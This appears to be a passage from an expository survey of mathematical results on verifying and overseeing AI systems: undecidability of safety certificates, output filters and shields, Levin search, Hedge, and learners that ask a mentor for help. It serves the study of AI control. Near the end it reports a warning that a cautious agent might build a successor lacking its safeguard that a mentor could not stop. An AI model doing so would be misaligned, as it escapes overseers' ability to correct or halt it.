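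Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the next version answers at most one input. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. It is hard only to find out whether the current version is safe.

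The conclusion is true for some other rewriting rules. Suppose every current program keeps the robot parked, and the next version runs the current program and enters the scanner room if that program halts. We then know the current program is safe, but predicting whether the next version is safe requires solving the halting problem.

He also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. But a robot could rewrite its route planner every night and still pass every action through the same shield. The shield's guarantee would hold as long as its model of the hospital was right, even though the robot's behaviour kept changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, though this limits self-improvement. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a practical system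 of this kind, in which the self-improvement loop can only tighten its own limits. A computer checks exhaustively, on a bounded model, that no action bypasses the safety controls.

Developers may also not need certainty. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies when a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change can accept infinitely many improvements while its chances of accepting a harmful change add up to a finite total. For example, if the chance is 1% for the first change and halves with each one after that, the total never exceeds 2%. The paper proves that such gates are possible in some settings and impossible in others.

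### Building only from approved parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem but argues that developers don't need a verdict on arbitrary programs. They can start with a finite set of components that they have proved safe and combine them only through operations that preserve safety, which produces infinitely many approved systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves a similar impossibility result about certifying a system's future goals, but notes that the result doesn't cover restricted classes of systems or checkers that may return no verdict.

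The difficult part is finding operations that preserve safety. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Adding more layers preserves this property but does not necessarily preserve safety. A program that moves the robot one metre towards the scanner room may be safe to run once but unsafe to run ten times.

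Since such a network halts, a computer could in principle test it on every input. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, so even for small CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 numbers of 8 bits each, this would require about 10^7398 tests. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to filter the output. A judge program replaces any answer it rejects with a harmless default, much as a shield replaces unsafe actions. This works with any network that halts, but it takes extra computation and makes the system less accurate whenever the default replaces a useful answer.

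The filter is the most plausible way to apply Melo and colleagues' proposal to trained networks. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights together, and nobody has safety proofs for the parts that would carry over to the whole network. The filter avoids this problem by leaving the network unapproved and relying entirely on the judge. As with a shield, programmers can write the judge by hand if a computer can recognise the forbidden outcomes. Otherwise they may have to train it, and the judge then needs its own safety argument. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

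Agents create another problem because they call a network repeatedly, and the loop may never end even though each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned or the check practical to run. Pérez-Acle's result on time limits shows how much computation the check can require in the worst case.

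Gumbau Mezquita objects that even if every system halts, no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He bases this on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. But he agrees that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed configuration. A hospital that buys one robot and approves each update separately doesn't need a certificate for every possible computer.

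How much capability is lost depends on how many useful programs the approved set leaves out. Linux already accepts such a loss for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the operating system, because its checker admits only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle classified every small model of a certain kind to measure how many safe ones a very crude rule would reject. The rule, which approves only models that never contain the forbidden operation, admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More careful checkers do better. Pérez-Acle's checker, run on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, judged the safety of 98.2% correctly and never gave a wrong verdict. These results don't show how much of a language model's useful work a checker would have to refuse.

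### Policies with zero volume

In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao (2025) argues that safe policies are too rare for training to find. He treats each possible setting of a neural network's weights as a point in space and claims that the robustly safe settings have zero volume. He infers that a search would have to fill the whole space to find one.

This inference fails even in a simple case. Suppose three motors lift a platform, which tips over unless they all run at exactly the same speed. If each speed can be anything from 0 to 1, the possible settings fill a cube, and the safe ones form a diagonal line through it. A line has no volume, so a random setting has zero probability of being safe. But there are infinitely many safe settings, and anyone can find one by giving all three motors the same speed.

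Training can find one too. Let the error be the sum of the squared differences between each speed and the average of all three. At speeds of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and the error changes at rates of 0.6, 0 and −0.6 as each speed increases. A gradient step that subtracts half of each rate from the corresponding speed sets all three motors to 0.6. Gradient training moves in the direction that reduces the error, which here leads straight to the line. Yao's argument that a typical path through the space would miss such a thin set applies to paths drawn without regard to the line.

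The proof that safe policies have zero volume also contains a mistake. In it, each policy has a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, and a policy counts as safe if its margin is at least ε. If any policy has a margin greater than ε, then all policies with close enough weights do too, so the safe policies have positive volume. Yao says that some change to the weights will push the margin below ε, but the proof works only if arbitrarily small changes can do this. The platform's safe settings have zero volume only because the speeds must be exactly equal. If the speeds may differ by up to 0.01, about 0.03% of the cube is safe.

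In the paper's experiment, safe policies were rare but could be found. Yao sampled 50,000 random linear policies, and 0.372% of them kept the probability of a hazard below 1%. Someone picking policies at random would need about 270 attempts on average to find one.

Another of his theorems counts the functions that take m bits and return one bit. If only one of them is safe, it is 1/2^(2^m) of the total, or about 1 in 10^308 for ten bits. But the safe function in his example always returns 0, which is about the easiest program to write.

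A second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), claims that as a network becomes more complex, the share of inputs at which small changes have only small effects shrinks towards zero. This is false as stated. If a network's final weights are all zero, changing the input never changes the output, whatever the network's size. Such a network is useless, but the theorem doesn't require the network to be useful.

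Positive volume doesn't make a policy easy to find either. If a policy is safe only when its settings contain a secret 100-digit code, the safe settings make up 1 part in 10^100 of the space. Neither random sampling nor gradient training has a realistic chance of finding them, as with the classifiers hidden behind a secret key.

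## Searching for a safe policy among candidates

Suppose a proof shows that one of many candidate policies is safe, but not which one. A developer could run every candidate and check the results, which requires a fast and reliable check. Alternatively, the developer could let the candidates vote and drop those that turn out to be wrong. Voting doesn't require such a check, but the system must either be able to survive its mistakes or have someone to ask for guidance.

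### Running every program at once

A computer that runs two methods side by side, each at half speed, finishes in at most twice the time the faster one needs alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains how Levin search extends this idea to all possible programs. *The New AI* traces the method to Leonid Levin's two-page paper on problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

An l-bit program gets a fraction 2^−l of the computing time. No program is the beginning of another, so the fractions add up to at most one. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, they would get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the time. Most programs print nonsense or never stop, so the search checks every output and ends at the first correct one.

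Suppose some program of l bits finds a correct answer, and running it and checking its answer takes t steps. The search gives this program one step in every 2^l, so it finishes by the time the search has taken 2^l × t steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the same bound. The table applies the bound to programs that would take one microsecond to run and check on their own.

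| Length of the program | Slowdown | Time the search may need |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and a useful robot controller is far longer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives this huge factor as the reason the method has little practical use.

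In theory, though, the method is powerful, because the slowdown doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If any program can factor large numbers in a time that grows only moderately with the number of digits, then so can Levin search, which we already know how to write. So when answers are easy to check, proving that a fast method exists also gives us one, though its constant factor is too large for practical use.

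Hutter reduced the factor to 5 and removed the need to check answers. His algorithm searches for proofs that a program solves the problem and runs only programs with such a proof. But the search adds a fixed number of steps, and the bound on that number doubles with every bit of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the bound exceeds 10^300 steps. The algorithm also needs an exact specification of the problem, and Hutter writes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified ones.

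### Fast tests that nobody can write down

Some proofs show that a fast method exists for a problem where Levin search can't directly provide one. The best-known examples come from graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A minor of a graph is any graph you can get from it by deleting points or lines, or by shrinking lines until their ends merge. If you can draw a graph without crossing lines, you can draw all its minors that way too. A graph can be drawn without crossings exactly when it has neither of two forbidden minors. One is five points all joined to each other, and the other is two groups of three points, with every point joined to all three in the other group.

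Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, in twenty papers published between 1983 and 2004, that every family of graphs that includes every minor of its members has a finite list of forbidden minors. For any graph on the list, a computer can quickly test whether a larger graph contains it as a minor. Trying each forbidden minor in turn is therefore a fast test for membership in the family, but the theorem doesn't provide the list needed to run it.

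*Nonconstructive tools for proving polynomial-time decidability* (Fellows and Langston, 1988) used this reasoning to show that fast algorithms exist for several problems whose difficulty had been unknown. It also proved that no algorithm can work out a graph family's list of forbidden minors when given only a procedure that decides which graphs belong to the family.

Levin search doesn't fill the gap directly, because such a test outputs only "yes" or "no", which the search can't check the way it can check a factor of a large number by dividing. Hutter gives two other examples of problems that don't fit Levin search: deciding whether a logical formula can be true and learning from reward.

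### Checking an answer and checking a policy

Checking a factor of a number takes one division, but checking a policy requires knowing what it does in every situation, and there may be far too many situations to go through one by one. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that using Levin search to find policies assumes there is a fast way to verify them. For arbitrary programs, no reliable checker approves every safe one, however long it runs.

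Testing a sample of situations is faster but can miss rare failures. A search makes this worse because it stops at the first program that passes. Suppose the test wrongly passes one unsafe program in a million, and a billion unsafe programs come before the safe one in the search order. About 1,000 of them would pass the test, so the search would almost certainly return an unsafe program.

The exception is a system whose model is small enough for a computer to check every state. But in that case, the algorithm that computes shields produces a safe policy directly, so there is no need to search through programs.

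### Following the majority

A robot that uses voting doesn't have to check a whole policy in advance. Suppose it has a million candidate policies, and one of them is always right. At each junction, every candidate votes left or right, and the robot finds out afterwards which was correct. The halving method follows the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far.

The robot makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs:

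1. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are wrong and drop out.
2. After M mistakes, at most 1,000,000/2^M candidates remain.
3. The perfect candidate never drops out, so at least one remains, and 2^M is at most 1,000,000.
4. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, M is at most 19.

An existence proof is directly useful here because the robot doesn't have to know which candidate is perfect. It may never find out, since several candidates may agree at every junction it meets. With a trillion candidates, the limit rises only to 39 mistakes. The computing time grows much faster, because the robot has to run every remaining candidate to count the votes.

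### When no candidate is perfect

If every candidate makes mistakes, the halving method may eventually drop them all. Hedge, an algorithm Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, instead lowers a candidate's weight after each mistake. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake multiplies its weight by e^−η, where η is a small positive number. At each junction, the robot picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it.

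Let N be the number of candidates, T the number of junctions, B the number of mistakes the best candidate makes, and M the number the robot makes on average. We can limit the difference between M and B by tracking the total weight:

1. The best candidate ends with a weight of e^(−ηB), so the total weight is at least that much.
2. At a junction where the robot has a probability p of going wrong, the total weight shrinks by a factor of at least e^(ηp − η²/8).
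3. The total starts at N, so e^(−ηB) ≤ N × e^(−ηM + η²T/8). Taking logarithms gives M − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
4. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and they add up to √((T/2) ln N).

For a million candidates and 10,000 junctions, the limit on extra mistakes is about 263. If the best candidate makes 100 mistakes, the robot makes at most about 363 on average. Over a million junctions the limit rises to about 2,628, but as a share of junctions it falls from 2.6% to 0.26%. Gradient training of a neural network has no comparable guarantee in general.

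### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Both bounds count mistakes, and both methods learn by making them. This is fine if a wrong turn only delays the robot by a minute. But if a wrong turn takes the robot into the scanner room, a limit of 19 mistakes doesn't prevent the first one. In the hospital with two unmarked doors, the halving method guarantees at most one mistake, but that mistake would be the accident the hospital wants to avoid.

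The robot could instead act only when all the remaining candidates agree, and otherwise ask somebody who knows. It would then never make a mistake, because the perfect candidate is always among those that agree. But each answer may eliminate only one candidate, so the robot might have to ask 999,999 times.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a system can ask a mentor for help less often. At each step, the system either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and these probabilities multiply, so a system that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the system's total added risk over the mentor's to approach zero as the planned number of steps T grows. The system never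 observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Local generalisation is the assumption that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Each situation is described by n numbers, which make it a point in n-dimensional space. Under this assumption, if the system uses the mentor's action from a situation at distance r instead of the mentor's action for the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L × r, where L is a constant.

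This assumption isn't enough. Suppose the situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The mentor's answer about one section doesn't help with the others. A system that asks 1,000 times in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and will guess wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any system that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

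### How often the system has to ask

The system can do better if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. A list of a million policies qualifies because of the halving bound. The system runs a version of Hedge on the candidates, occasionally querying the mentor at random to update their weights. Before it follows a candidate, it looks for a situation within distance ε of the current one in which the mentor took the action the candidate recommends. If it finds none, it asks the mentor.

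Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits how much risk each one adds. If the system makes R mistakes on average, the total extra risk is at most L × ε × R. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more answers to cover the space of situations. Halving ε in ten dimensions multiplies the number of answers needed by up to 2^10, or 1,024.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improved the balance between the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the system asks for help. Both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table's values for this quantity omit constant factors and logarithms, so they show only how the bounds scale.

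| Numbers that describe a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question, for T = 1 million | T at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a robot using raw images would have to ask for help almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded examples so that the system doesn't have to cover the whole input space with questions.

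Plaut and colleagues also extended the guarantee to systems that need to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, a system can only guess which is which. Some earlier measures of success compared a system with the best it could do in the situations it had reached, so a system in Hell counted as successful because nothing it did there made any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the system with a mentor who started from the same place, so the shortfall of a system in Hell includes all the reward the mentor earned in Heaven. By this measure, their system's average shortfall per step still approaches zero, at about the rate in the table.

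### Doing nothing instead of asking

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers the case where no mentor is available. The system can either abstain, which is always safe and gives a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in familiar situations, and its value changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

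Trying the policy just once can lead to an infinite expected loss. Suppose its value is 1 minus the distance from familiar situations. The first situation is at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average distance and the expected loss are both infinite. Many standard learning methods begin by trying every option once.

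Liaw and Plaut's method tries the policy only within a limited distance of familiar situations, and stops using it wherever the results show that it does harm. If the situations keep coming from the same distribution, the method's average shortfall per step approaches zero. But when every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee this, because a single trial may add about as much to the shortfall as abstaining throughout. The method also requires abstaining to be safe, but stopping a robot, for example, isn't always safe.

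### Expecting the worst from anything new

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers every environment that a program could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight, much as Levin search does. This approach doesn't need a measure of distance between situations. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers a large loss of −L possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. If the value it predicts falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over for that step.

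Mentors also take over at random, though less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% a step, then around the billionth step a mentor takes over with probability 1 in 1,000 and stays in control for about 35 steps, so mentors are in control about 3% of the time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor, or better, on almost all steps.

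They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own planning is never the first to trigger a simple event. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it from the record of what has happened. For a program of K bits, L has to be at least 2^K times a constant, so a 100-bit program requires an imagined loss of about 10^30 times that constant. Increasing L makes the agent more cautious and proportionally raises the bound on how often it needs a mentor for safety. If the mentors cause the event often enough, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

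Nobody can run this agent, because no algorithm can compute its predictions exactly. It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve an easily recognised result that its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor that lacks the same safeguard and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What the mentor must already know

The mentor has to know a safe action in every situation where the system asks. An overseer who blocks bad proposals has a harder task, because they have to recognise every dangerous action. A driver who takes the wheel, for example, needs only one safe way to continue. But for the hospital's two doors, the mentor must already know which one leads to the ward.

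A learner that approaches its mentor's level of safety inherits the mentor's errors. Plaut and colleagues wrote in 2024 that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. The mentor doesn't have to be the best performer, however. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the system eventually earns nearly the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the environment.

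The system also has to detect when it should ask for help. In the theorems based on distance, it must measure exactly how far a new situation is from those the mentor has already handled. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the robot mistakes a new corridor for a familiar one, it won't ask, even if a mentor nearby knows that the corridor leads to the scanner room.
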